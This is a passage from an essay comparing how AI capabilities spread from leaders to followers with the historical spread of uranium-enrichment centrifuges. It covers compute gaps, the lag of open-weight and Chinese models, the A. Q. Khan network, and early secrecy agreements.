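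The bottom row is the least certain. Methods that work best on large runs help less as the required run shrinks, so the compute needed may not keep falling tenfold a year down to 10²³ FLOP. The costs also cover only the final training run. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on final runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Similarly, Kemp and Acton disagreed about enrichment because a finished plant costs far less than learning to build one.

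### The access effect and the performance effect

Falling training costs help the leading developers as well as those behind them. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects. The *access effect* is that achieving a given level of performance takes less money over time, so more developers can do it. The *performance effect* is that a given amount of money buys more performance over time, so the developers who spend the most move further ahead.

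They illustrate this with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches X first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then, the large investor has gone well beyond X. Efficiency gains therefore spread old capabilities and also let the largest investors develop new ones first. If X is dangerous, the large investor will probably discover the danger first and have some time to prepare defences.

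Leaders keep their advantage only while better performance remains useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so richer developers have had little to gain since then. When performance is close to its maximum, the access effect continues but the performance effect fades, and followers catch up.

The model is based on the assumptions that performance depends mainly on compute and that there is enough training data. It also includes three simplifying assumptions about developers, which the authors later relax: each spends a constant amount on compute, all benefit equally from new methods, and none can use an AI model that someone else trained.

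Spending has not been constant. An entry in Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending grows about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Access to new methods isn't equal either. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in 2019 but published almost none of this information about GPT-4 in 2023. Both departures from the theory favour the leaders. The last assumption is also wrong, but in a way that favours followers, because distillation, open release and theft give them abilities they could not have trained for themselves. The theory therefore cannot predict whether the lag between leaders and followers will grow or shrink.

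### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI measures the capability lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has come from the United States. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, open-weight models, many of them Chinese, lagged the leading model by an average of four months. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. This test is generous because an open model counts as having caught up even if it is probably still a little worse. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

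The size of the gap gives a similar figure. Open models were 8 index points behind on average, and Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap is about seven months of progress. This may be an underestimate, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models.

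Tests of particular skills give similar results. In August 2026, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* reported a British government finding that the best open models were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put that lag at six to seven months in October. The same page reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier within a year, though this finding concerns running a model at home rather than training one.

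Other reports describe the gap between Chinese and US models as nearly closed. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews staff, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance shortfall of Chinese models at a record low of 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%. But in late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months.

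These figures can all be right because some measure a gap in scores and others a gap in time. When a benchmark becomes easy, everyone's scores crowd together near the top, so the percentage gap narrows even if followers take as long as before to match each new model. The timing of the measurement also matters. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leading company jumps ahead with a new method, such as training models to reason, and others then work out what it did and catch up. The gap will therefore look much smaller just after a strong Chinese release than just after an American breakthrough. Six or seven months is a fair estimate of the lag for the best open-weight models in late 2026, and the Chinese lag is probably similar.

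### Why cheaper training has not shortened the lag

Open-weight models were about three months behind on average between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months behind in early 2026. Training costs fell many times over in those years, yet the lag did not shrink. A little algebra on the model of Pilz and colleagues shows why. Suppose the leader has K times as much training compute as the follower, methods improve g-fold a year for both, and the follower's compute grows s-fold a year. The follower then matches what the leader can do today after:

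lag in years = ln K / ln(g × s)

If the compute gap is tenfold, efficiency triples every year and the follower's budget stays constant, the lag is 2.1 years, as in the worked example. If the follower's compute also triples every year, the lag falls to about 13 months. If compute triples and efficiency grows tenfold each year, the lag is about eight months, which is close to the measured value. However, nobody knows K or s precisely, and the formula ignores distillation.

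The formula doesn't include the cost of a capability, so that cost can fall every year without changing the lag, as long as the compute gap and the rates of improvement stay the same. Followers can catch up only if progress speeds up or if they get compute or methods that bring them closer to the leader.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether followers can make up for having less compute than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. Inventing better algorithms is unlikely to offset this, because testing them takes compute and the richer companies can also pay more for researchers. Copying helps, but the leaders copy too, and a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Distillation helps followers much more than leaders. Epoch AI tentatively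 guesses that it reduces a tenfold disadvantage severalfold without eliminating it. On this account, the lag between leaders and followers has been stable because the compute gap has been roughly stable.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that one of the largest AI data centres in China has computing capacity equal to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

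Horinger reached this size in August 2026. Epoch AI's records show that the world's largest AI data centre was about that size in August 2024, so China was two years behind on this measure, while its models were only months behind. The lag in models was shorter partly because a country's developers don't depend on one site. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

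The ratio for new chips is worse for China. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Nvidia to produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. The record for the largest data centre has been doubling every seven months, but Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger site in China will less than double by early 2028. China could narrow the gap by importing chips and renting computing power abroad.

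If the overall compute gap did widen from tenfold to 25-fold, the lag in the fastest of the three cases would grow from eight months to about 11. A hundredfold gap would extend it only to 16 months, because the lag depends on the logarithm of the gap. A one-time cut in a follower's compute therefore causes only a limited delay. Stopping that compute from growing has a larger effect, because the gap and the lag then keep growing for as long as the leader adds compute.

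## How centrifuges spread through suppliers and the Khan network

Followers in AI partly catch up by copying the leaders, and most governments that wanted centrifuges tried to do the same. Drawings, components, finished machines and experienced people all crossed borders, but rarely together, so a country that obtained one often lacked the rest. Historians can trace these transfers in unusual detail because Libya opened its programme to inspectors in 2003 and several sellers talked to investigators or journalists.

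### How Khan got Urenco's designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven. In May 1972 he joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that did work for Urenco, the joint enrichment company of West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain. Western governments had agreed in 1960 to keep centrifuge research secret, and Urenco's plant in Almelo had rules that were strict on paper. But according to Breivik and Toft's *The A. Q. Khan network* (2007), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, Khan was inside the plant within a week of starting work. He had no official clearance to enter, but his employers consented, and nobody stopped him from moving into more sensitive areas. In late 1974 he got the job of translating documents on the newest German centrifuges and had 16 days alone with them.

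Khan's thesis supervisor had recommended him for the post because his skills suited it, and there is no evidence that Pakistan planted him there. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and in September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his help. He was told that Pakistan would need him but that he should stay in the Netherlands for a while and learn more.

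Frits Veerman, a photographer at FDO, says he warned his superiors about Khan in 1975, after Khan asked him for pictures of centrifuges. Dutch intelligence officers had been watching Khan since soon after he started. According to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him, so that they could keep monitoring him. FDO moved him off enrichment work in October 1975, and on 15 December he left for Pakistan with copied drawings and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. Afterwards Urenco blamed FDO, FDO blamed the Dutch security authorities, and the authorities blamed Urenco. A Dutch court convicted Khan of espionage in his absence in 1983, but he won his appeal two years later because he had not been properly served the summons.

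An article from the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, suggests that the list of suppliers may have been worth more to Pakistan than the drawings. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery points out in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025) that the drawings were incomplete and partly wrong, and that Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan copied it. The drawings also didn't explain why the designers chose particular materials and dimensions. The firms on the list, however, already knew how to make working parts.

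### Why European firms sold and governments held back

Pakistan began buying before Khan left the Netherlands. In August 1975 S.A. Butt, a physicist at its embassy in Belgium, approached a Dutch company for the electrical equipment that controls centrifuge motors. In July 1976 Bhutto gave Khan control of a separate enrichment laboratory, later named Khan Research Laboratories (KRL). Khan built a plant at Kahuta. Pakistan had little of the industry he needed, so parts, materials and know-how came from abroad. None of this broke the NPT, because Pakistan had never signed it.

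Much of the trade was legal for the sellers. Most Western countries controlled the export of complete centrifuges and their major parts, but not of the basic components that go into them. Two Dutch companies supplied 6,200 unfinished tubes for rotors, the part of the machine that spins. The Dutch government asked them not to, but no export ban covered the tubes, and the companies decided the order was too big to turn down. Breivik and Toft find the same attitude in most of the European firms that sold to Pakistan, including some that were partly state-run. The trade continued into the 1990s, when Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman who had known Khan since their student days in Delft, was still sending Pakistan about one shipment a week despite warnings from Dutch export officials.

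The sellers mostly wanted money, but some also offered a justification. The journalist Steve Coll interviewed several for The New Yorker, and Perkovich discusses their answers in *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network* (2006). Peter Griffin, a British businessman and long-time supplier to Pakistan, told Coll that the world was safer if everybody had "a big stick" than if only a couple of people did. Griffin says he sold only what was legal, and he denies any part in Khan's later exports to other countries. Daniel Geiges, a Swiss engineer in South Africa, worked on equipment that went into Libya's order. He told Coll he was three years from retirement. He might have lost his post and part of his pension if he had reported the job, and he would have looked a fool if the contract turned out to be legal.

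Perkovich doesn't excuse either man, but he argues that a nuclear order with one rule for states that have the bomb and another for everyone else gives such people an easy justification and gives other governments an excuse to avoid the burden of enforcement. Geiges's explanation is more ordinary and probably more common. He had doubts, but his situation gave him no incentive to act on them.

Governments that knew about the trade let it continue because they wanted intelligence on it or needed Pakistan as an ally. Khan travelled repeatedly to the Netherlands in the 1980s without trouble because, officials later said, the CIA hoped to learn more about his methods and contacts. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1977 and again in 1979 over its nuclear purchases, but waived these sanctions from 1981 to 1989 because it needed help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. It kept waiving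 them even though a State Department memo from 1983 shows that American officials knew by then of a Pakistani weapons programme based on stolen European technology.

How much time the purchases saved Pakistan depends on how success is measured. Laufer dates its first enriched uranium to April 1978, less than two years after Khan got his laboratory, about as fast as the unaided programmes that Kemp studied. But Kahuta wasn't fully operational until 1984. Pakistan could buy centrifuge parts from foreign firms, but not the skill needed to keep thousands of centrifuges running. Under political pressure for quick results, its engineers put speed before precision, and centrifuges broke down and needed replacing. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge design, compared with about two for the unaided programmes.

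### Iraq's German suppliers

Iraq ran a secret centrifuge programme in the late 1980s. It had no one like Khan inside Urenco, so it bought both know-how and equipment from European companies and individuals, most of them German. *Preventing Illegal Exports*, a collection of case studies, uses the programme to illustrate how much time governments spend planning such purchases. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found centrifuges adapted from German Urenco designs.

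Some companies had helped several countries. In *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005), David Albright, a former IAEA inspector, and his colleague Corey Hinderstein single out Leybold Heraeus, a German maker of vacuum equipment. They write that the company and its sister firms were major suppliers to secret weapons programmes in Iraq, Iran, South Africa and Pakistan until Leybold reformed itself in the early 1990s. A firm that had learned what one centrifuge programme needed could offer the same goods to the next, and so could any employee who left to work for himself.

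Khan also approached Iraq. Albright and Hinderstein's later article, *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (2006), describes Iraqi memos that UN inspectors found in 1995. According to one, dated October 1990, a man who said he represented Khan offered Iraq's intelligence service bomb designs, help with enrichment, and European materials through a company in Dubai. Iraq had invaded Kuwait two months earlier and was under a UN embargo. Its nuclear officials suspected a trap and advised asking for a sample, which they later said never came. Khan and the Pakistani government denied making the offer.

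### How the buying network began to sell

By 1990 Khan had been selling for several years. In the mid-1980s he began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan's programme needed. Western intelligence agencies thought of him as a buyer and reportedly could not understand the extra orders. Pakistan was also replacing its first centrifuge, the P-1, with a faster model, the P-2, which left him with old machines to dispose of. Albright and Hinderstein say money, pan-Islamism and hostility to Western controls motivated him to sell, and that the sales also gave his foreign partners more work.

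Khan did little to hide what he was doing. From 1987 his scientists published papers with centrifuge details that Western governments treated as secret, and in them Khan wrote that he wanted to "pierce the clouds of the so-called secrecy". In November 2000, KRL had a stand at an arms fair in Karachi, where a reporter from the defence publisher Jane's picked up a brochure of nuclear products. The staff assured visitors that the government had approved everything on offer for export.

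Much of what outsiders know about the selling side comes from B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman whom Malaysian police questioned. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) published the findings. Tahir met Khan after 1985 while selling air-conditioning equipment to KRL, and his computer company in Dubai later served as a front for shipments and payments. Tahir named other middlemen from Germany, Switzerland, Turkey and Britain, some of whom had apparently known Khan since his years in the Netherlands. He described a loose network without a fixed hierarchy. According to Breivik and Toft, most of its members gathered in one place only once, at Tahir's wedding in Dubai, which Khan paid for.

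Tahir said that his part began in 1994 or 1995, when Khan asked him to send two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran by way of Dubai. An Iranian paid about $3 million for them in cash, delivered in two briefcases. Libya's order was far larger, and the network hired workshops outside Pakistan to fill it. Each workshop made a few kinds of parts and sent them under false papers to Dubai, where the network repacked them for Libya. Firms in 13 countries supplied or made equipment for the order, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008). Probably only a few people in each workshop knew what they were making.

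The best-documented workshop is Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, a Malaysian factory with about 30 permanent staff. It made about 15% of the components for Libya's order. Tahir told the company that the parts were for the oil and gas industry and sent it a Swiss consultant, Urs Tinner, who took back his drawings after each part was finished and deleted the files from the factory's computer. When Tinner left in October 2003, he reportedly took his hard disk with him. Malaysian nuclear experts who later saw photographs of the parts could not say for certain what they were for.

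The police concluded that SCOPE's managers had not known either. American officials reportedly doubted this. The finding was convenient, because the prime minister's son was the largest shareholder in the parent company (Council on Foreign Relations, *NONPROLIFERATION*, 2005). But Tinner's care with the drawings makes more sense if the people around him didn't know.

SCOPE's order was worth about 13 million Malaysian ringgit, or $3.4 million. Laufer and some others give $13 million, probably because someone mistook ringgit for dollars. Libya paid far more for the whole package. The CIA believed Khan had charged Libya $100 million. When American officials cited this figure, the Libyans said they had thought the price was $200 million, according to *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), from the British defence institute RUSI.

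### The BBC China and Khan's confession

American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping equipment to Libya, and by 2003 they had informants inside the network. They tracked SCOPE's fourth shipment from the factory to Dubai, where it was loaded onto a German-owned ship, the BBC China. On 4 October 2003 the ship made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy, and officials removed five containers. The Malaysian police listed more than 25,000 aluminium parts from the containers, packed in wooden boxes that still carried SCOPE's logo.

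The agencies kept quiet about the seizure at first. It gave the two governments physical evidence of the trade that they could use in private without exposing their informants. Talks about Libya's weapons were already under way, and the seizure showed Muammar Gaddafi how much the other side knew. On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme. The search at Taranto had missed another container of centrifuge parts, which was still aboard the BBC China when it reached Libya the following March. The Libyans reported the container to the Americans and the IAEA.

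Libya's disclosures made it hard for Pakistan to protect Khan. In early 2004 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, phoned President Pervez Musharraf and told him that Washington would go public within weeks. Pakistan then detained Khan, and on 4 February he confessed on television that he had sold nuclear technology and said that nobody had authorised him. Musharraf pardoned him within a day but kept him under house arrest. Foreign investigators could question him only in writing, through Pakistani officials. He died in 2021. The affair led to UN Security Council Resolution 1540, on national export laws. By early 2007 it had also led to about fifteen prosecutions abroad, but Pakistan had prosecuted none of the people it had questioned.

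### What Pakistan's government knew

Musharraf maintained that Khan had acted alone. He said the bomb programme could succeed only if its scientists had full autonomy and nobody else knew what they were doing. He also said he had long suspected Khan, whom he had forced into retirement in March 2001, but that the United States gave him no evidence until autumn 2003. Khan's televised confession supported this version.

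In other versions, according to Breivik and Toft, Khan claimed that army officers had approved the transfers to Iran, that two people close to Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto had pressed him to make them, and that army chiefs knew of his dealings with North Korea. One of the generals he named, Jehangir Karamat, denies it.

Witnesses also contradict one another about the Iranian deal. Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, says General Mirza Aslam Beg, the army chief from 1988 to 1991, told him in 1990 that Pakistan would share nuclear technology with Iran if American support fell short. Robert Oakley, the US ambassador, says Beg told him a year later of an understanding to trade nuclear help for oil and conventional weapons. Beg calls Rowen's account a lie, though he has admitted that Khan told him about a transfer of used centrifuges. Bhutto said her policy was not to export nuclear technology,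 and that the army must have known what was happening. Beg refused her access to KRL while she was prime minister.

Most specialists doubt that Khan could have managed without at least tacit approval from powerful people. He could use cargo planes, customs officers did not inspect his imports or exports, and he had acquired a hotel in Mali and several luxury estates on a government salary. Official involvement may have differed from customer to customer. Albright and Hinderstein consider North Korea the customer that the government is most likely to have known about. This is plausible because Pakistan was buying North Korean missiles in the same years and KRL worked on both missiles and enrichment. Khan needed less official help with the later Libyan order because most of it never passed through Pakistan.

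### What the customers did with their purchases

| Customer | What the network supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Drawings and sample parts in 1987, equipment for about 500 older machines in the mid-1990s, drawings of the newer model in 1996 | Nearly 3,000 machines installed by November 2007 |
| Libya | 20 older machines and parts for 200 more from 1997, two newer machines in 2000, many parts for an order of 10,000, bomb documents | One successful test of a single machine by 2000, no complete cascade |
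| North Korea | About two dozen machines and measuring equipment around 2000 | A plant with about 2,000 machines by 2010 |

Of the Khan network's customers, Libya ordered the most but made the least progress. A foreign expert worked with Libyan technicians from the early 1980s until 1992 without producing a centrifuge that ran. Khan first offered Libya his technology in January 1984, but a senior Libyan turned him down because the country lacked the people and the industry. In 1991 Libya bought drawings and some parts from him but thought them poor value, and a UN embargo the next year stopped the rest of the deal. Libya originally told the IAEA that its programme with Khan dated from 1995. It revised this account only after members of the network had given inspectors a different one, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*.

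Assembled centrifuges helped Libya more. It received its first in 1997 and had one running by October 2000. It then started on three small cascades but had finished none by April 2002, when it moved the equipment for security reasons. Libya had also ordered 10,000 newer machines, which would have needed about a million parts. The parts began to arrive in bulk in December 2002, but none were rotating parts, so Libya could not complete a single machine from them. A South African workshop had tried to make the rotors for the network and failed.

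Libya had also bought a workshop to make parts itself, and the network twice sent seven or eight Libyan technicians to Spain for courses on one of the machine tools. Albright and Hinderstein thought Libya might have assembled the plant in another four or five years. That estimate seems optimistic for a programme that had not completed a 64-machine cascade. The bomb documents, apparently for a Chinese warhead from the 1960s, were detailed and almost complete. Libya said it had done nothing with them, and the IAEA judged that Libya could not have made the components.

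Iran's centrifuge program began small. A handwritten offer from 1987 included drawings for a complete plant and materials for 2,000 centrifuges, according to an IAEA report (2006). Iran says it took only drawings and some components of two dismantled machines, and assigned three researchers to the project for the next six years. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2007) found this account consistent with the other evidence, or at least not in conflict with it. Most of the equipment in the next deal, in 1993, had belonged to Libya, whose equipment was largely in storage in Dubai because of the embargo. The parts were so poor that the network gave Iran the P-2 drawings as compensation. Iran says it left these unused until 2002 because it could not yet master centrifuge manufacture.

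Iran's older centrifuges passed their tests only at the end of the 1990s. By late 2007, twenty years after the first purchase, Iran had 18 cascades at Natanz, and they were taking in less uranium than the IAEA expected of such a plant. Iran improved a good deal after that. RUSI counts at least ten centrifuge models developed by Iran since the network's first drawings arrived.

North Korea bought little, as far as anyone can show, and built faster. The evidence is thin because Pyongyang long denied having a centrifuge programme and inspectors were not there. One American intelligence source said it ordered parts for about 2,000 machines. If so, its later plant was less of an achievement than if it had started with only the two dozen samples. Montgomery thinks North Korea made better choices than Iran and Libya, because it chose the P-2 and moved quickly to making the parts at home, probably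 by 2009. In 2010 it showed its plant to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

North Koreans also visited KRL until at least 2001, and their engineers may have learned things there that they could not have learned from drawings. But Iran reportedly sent scientists to Pakistan for training too, so such contact cannot be the whole explanation. North Korea also had experience from its own plutonium programme. Its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's help did not bring that test forward, whatever it added to the country's later stockpile.

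### Whether the network sped up proliferation

Albright and Hinderstein share the usual view that the Khan network did enormous damage. They think it unlikely that Iran could have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges without the network's help. Braun and Chyba see a wider danger in nuclear trade among countries outside the original group of suppliers, because non-proliferation policy has traditionally relied on limiting supply.

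Montgomery, by contrast, calls the net effect of the centrifuge's spread a non-proliferation success. In his account, Khan's customers wanted a shortcut but got incomplete plans, worn parts and a difficult machine, and had nobody to teach them the original designers' tacit knowledge. Khan himself said that the Iranians and Libyans lacked infrastructure, trained people and know-how. Buying from Khan also made his customers easier to detect. Their centrifuges all used the same parts, so analysts who knew what one order looked like could recognise the next. The discovery of the suppliers revealed the buyers' plans as well as Pakistan's. Knowledge of the machines later helped saboteurs attack Iran's enrichment plant, most famously with the Stuxnet computer virus.

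He is less convincing when he argues that the purchases slowed the buyers down. His main evidence is that Pakistan took six years and other countries took two, but those were mostly industrial countries, and American analysts in 1964 had expected a country like Pakistan to need much longer than they did. The comparison also concerns the theft from Urenco, not Khan's later sales. Libya had no working centrifuge after a decade with a hired expert and got one only by buying from Khan. Iran's slow start may have been due more to its staff of three than to bad drawings.

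Montgomery's argument that Khan delayed Iran depends on what Iran would have done without Khan, and Kemp disagrees with Albright and Hinderstein about that. Iran told the IAEA that it had turned to the black market after failing to get most of the technology it wanted by other routes, which suggests that in the mid-1980s its own officials did not expect to manage alone. Most likely, Khan gave Iran an early start with a bad machine, and the early start mattered more in the end because Iranian engineers had two decades to work on its faults.

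The evidence for exposure is better. Investigators followed parts from a Malaysian factory to a ship in the Mediterranean, and Libya gave up its programme within three months of the seizure. But exposure came late, and a traceable supply chain restrains buyers only if somebody is prepared to act on what it reveals. Dutch officers were already watching Khan in the early 1970s. By the time anyone shut his business down, Iran had both sets of drawings, North Korea had its samples, and Libya had plans for a bomb. Montgomery writes that the network lasted only until it seemed dangerous, which is a generous description of how governments acted after watching for decades. He also concedes that they could have made better use of North Korea's telltale order for aluminium tubes.

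Montgomery's reasoning applies better to AI chips than to model weights. Smuggled chips, like the goods in Libya's crates, can be traced, and it takes skilled people to put them to use. Copied model weights are much harder to trace and take much less skill to use. The closest equivalent in Khan's network was its data. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including information on weapon design, was in electronic form, which made it easier to use and pass on. Inspectors sealed Libya's bomb documents and stored them outside the country, but members of the network had a substantial amount of weapons information of their own, some of it more up to date than a related document found in Iran.

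## Keeping the know-how secret

Khan got his drawings despite secrecy rules from 1960 and 1961. Those rules were the first centrifuge controls that several governments agreed on, and they aimed to stop other countries from learning how to build the machines. The United States had taken a simpler step in 1954, when it blocked a single sale.

### Brazil's order for three machines

In June 1954 an American diplomat in Rio de Janeiro learned that Brazil had secretly sent three chemists to West Germany to study centrifuges under Wilhelm Groth, who had worked on them for Nazi Germany's nuclear project. Burr (2015) recounts the episode in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, using declassified American documents. Allied occupation law still tightly limited enrichment in West Germany. Brazil nevertheless applied openly to buy three low-capacity centrifuges from a German firm, and the admiral in charge assured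 the American high commissioner that they were for peaceful use. The State Department considered the sale "contrary to U.S. interests", and the occupation authorities refused it in November.

No document explaining the State Department's reasons has surfaced. The three machines would have needed many years to make enough HEU for a bomb. Burr thinks officials probably objected to almost any country acquiring even basic enrichment technology before there were international rules for it. The refusal could not last, because the occupation was about to end and West Germany would then control its own exports. Brazil received the centrifuges a few years later and had them running by 1959. In 1960 a State Department official called them slightly obsolete and saw no particular cause for concern.

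That same year, Charles Marshall, the AEC's director of classification, told Congress that Brazil lacked the knowledge to copy the machines it had bought. If he was right, blocking sales of a few machines mattered less than stopping the spread of know-how.

### Four governments agree on secrecy

The AEC wanted to classify new centrifuge work, so that only people with a security clearance could see it. This would achieve little while West German and Dutch researchers worked openly, so Secretary of State Christian Herter wanted West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain to adopt the same rules.

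Some of his own officials disagreed. Arthur Hartman, who worked on European affairs, foresaw "terrible problems". He thought German companies might suspect Washington of protecting its monopoly on reactor fuel and ignore both governments. He preferred an internationally controlled plant, or joint research under Euratom, the European atomic energy community. But the National Security Archive documents show that a Euratom scheme might have given France the information, and the AEC had been unable to approve French security.

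The West Germans had renounced nuclear weapons in 1954 as a condition of joining a Western European defence pact, and they worried that secret nuclear research would look like preparation to break that promise. Karl Carstens, a senior diplomat, suggested that scientists could simply agree among themselves not to leak sensitive information, but Herter thought this was weak.

John McCone, the AEC's chairman, supported classification without much confidence in it. He told a congressional committee in August 1960 that controlling the secret "might be an almost entirely impossible thing", since an industrial country such as Switzerland could develop centrifuges if it chose. He still thought it was "worth trying". Earlier he had told Herter that secrecy and export controls would work only for a while. His longer-term idea was to fill the market with cheap American reactor fuel, so that other countries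 had less reason to make their own. As Burr points out, McCone did not explain how this would restrain a government that wanted weapons.

When American officials visited Bonn, The Hague and London in July 1960, they found the Germans more open to secrecy than they had expected. But German law did not allow Bonn to classify information that Britain or the Netherlands left open, so each country's decision depended on the others'. British experts doubted that classification would work. They said so much was already in print that a country could probably link centrifuges together and make highly enriched uranium, though inefficiently. The Dutch physicist Jacob Kistemaker agreed that the Germans had published widely, but pointed out that they had not released their practical know-how. He thought keeping that secret might be the key to restricting the technology.

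The talks soon leaked. In August the trade publication Nucleonics Week reported the American request in accurate detail, and a West German diplomat complained that if this was what Americans called classification, his government might be better off without it. On 11 October The New York Times and The Washington Post ran front-page stories about the cheaper route to a bomb. Two days later West Germany confirmed that it was classifying centrifuge work and said it had acted at American suggestion. The Dutch followed in early 1961. The attempt to hide the centrifuge had made it better known, and Montgomery raises a similar concern about today's export controls on new technologies, which may show other countries what is worth having.

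The four governments never wrote down their "gentlemen's agreement", but they kept to it. An AEC task force found that only 495 Americans had held clearances for centrifuge information by late 1966, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and more than 500,000 for nuclear weapons. (Burr also cites a figure of 600 from the same study.) The number was low partly because the United States enriched its uranium by diffusion and had no centrifuge plants to staff. It also excludes the many people without clearances who could read what was already public. The task force wanted to keep the restrictions, but it acknowledged that a country might make significant progress without any secret information.

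### What was already public

Secrecy came late because the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had not thought the centrifuge worth guarding. The AEC staff report *Gas Centrifuge Method of Isotope Separation* (1960) records that the United States did not expect to need a centrifuge plant and believed the method could not compete with diffusion. A committee recommended a proper development programme in 1954, but nobody carried it out. Centrifuge research was officially secret, but the rules let the AEC declassify experimental work on the machine's mechanical design until it became clear that the work could help produce uranium-235 in quantity. The AEC had also licensed a company in Santa Fe to import seven German centrifuges for commercial research.

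The most important disclosure came from a small AEC-funded project. Gernot Zippe, the Austrian engineer whose design Union Carbide's team had used, had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union and then for the German company Degussa. He joined the project at the University of Virginia in 1958. It stayed unclassified because Degussa was entitled to information about his work and because, as a foreigner, he could not join a classified project. The managers knew the work was sensitive, and they classified a separate paper of his about linking centrifuges, which the arrangement with Degussa did not cover. But his main report, dated July 1960, was unclassified. That same month, American officials were asking three allies to keep such work secret.

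Zippe had to return to Degussa once the AEC classified its centrifuge research, and he took his knowledge with him. His report had already begun to circulate, and the British used it to start their own programme. Mahdi Obeidi, who later ran Iraq's programme, says he got a copy from an Italian on the original distribution list. Inventors had also filed several German patents on centrifuges in October 1958, and patents are public. The agreement of 1960–61 could therefore protect only later improvements.

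### Nine countries that used public information

In a 2017 study, Kemp traced how centrifuge technology reached nine countries, among them Australia, Brazil and Japan. As far as anyone knows, none of the nine set out to build weapons with its centrifuges straight away, but all became capable of doing so. Kemp concludes that public information and basic technology are enough for proliferation, and that neither secrecy nor technology controls can reliably prevent it.

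Some countries had worked on an older American type of centrifuge before they took up the Soviet one. He calculates that this experience shortened their later work by an average of only 0.3 months, with an uncertainty of almost 12 months either way. The average suggests that the published Soviet design helped far more than practice with a worse one, but the uncertainty is so large that experience could have saved a country most of a year.

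The study is good evidence that classification in 1960 came too late to stop the basic centrifuge from spreading. It is weaker evidence about what earlier secrecy could have done, because the Soviet design was no longer secret when these countries took it up. The Union Carbide forecasts, which estimated that knowledge of American work would save two to three years, give a rough idea of what the United States lost by publishing. Kemp notes that one of Brazil's designs closely resembled what a group of foreign experts had shared with Iraq, so Brazil may have had private help as well as published documents.

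Secrecy did more to protect advanced machines, which Zippe's report did not describe in full. According to Nextgov, Kemp himself would keep some controls because they limit the spread of higher-performance centrifuges. Pakistan had to steal its advanced design and still struggled to use it.

Secrecy has to begin before publication, because nobody can recall a report that foreign engineers already have. It also needs few holders, all following the same rules, because one open programme can reveal what the others withhold. Even then something usually leaks, so secrecy works best when people need tacit knowledge to use what they have stolen. Centrifuges did require a fair amount of tacit knowledge, but their basic design was published before secrecy began.

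### Published methods and people who change jobs

Most of the basic methods of AI have been public for years. Google researchers described the Transformer in a 2017 paper, and later developers built on it. Leading companies now publish much less, but this has usually delayed their competitors by only months. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It hid the raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well. DeepSeek also released the model's weights and a paper explaining its method, so a way to train reasoning models became public, as the design of Zippe's centrifuge had.

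In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) takes R1 as evidence that restrictions on access and exports cannot by themselves prevent the development of highly capable models. This is true, but a four-month delay can still be useful if the developer or a government uses it, for example to fix software that a new model can attack.
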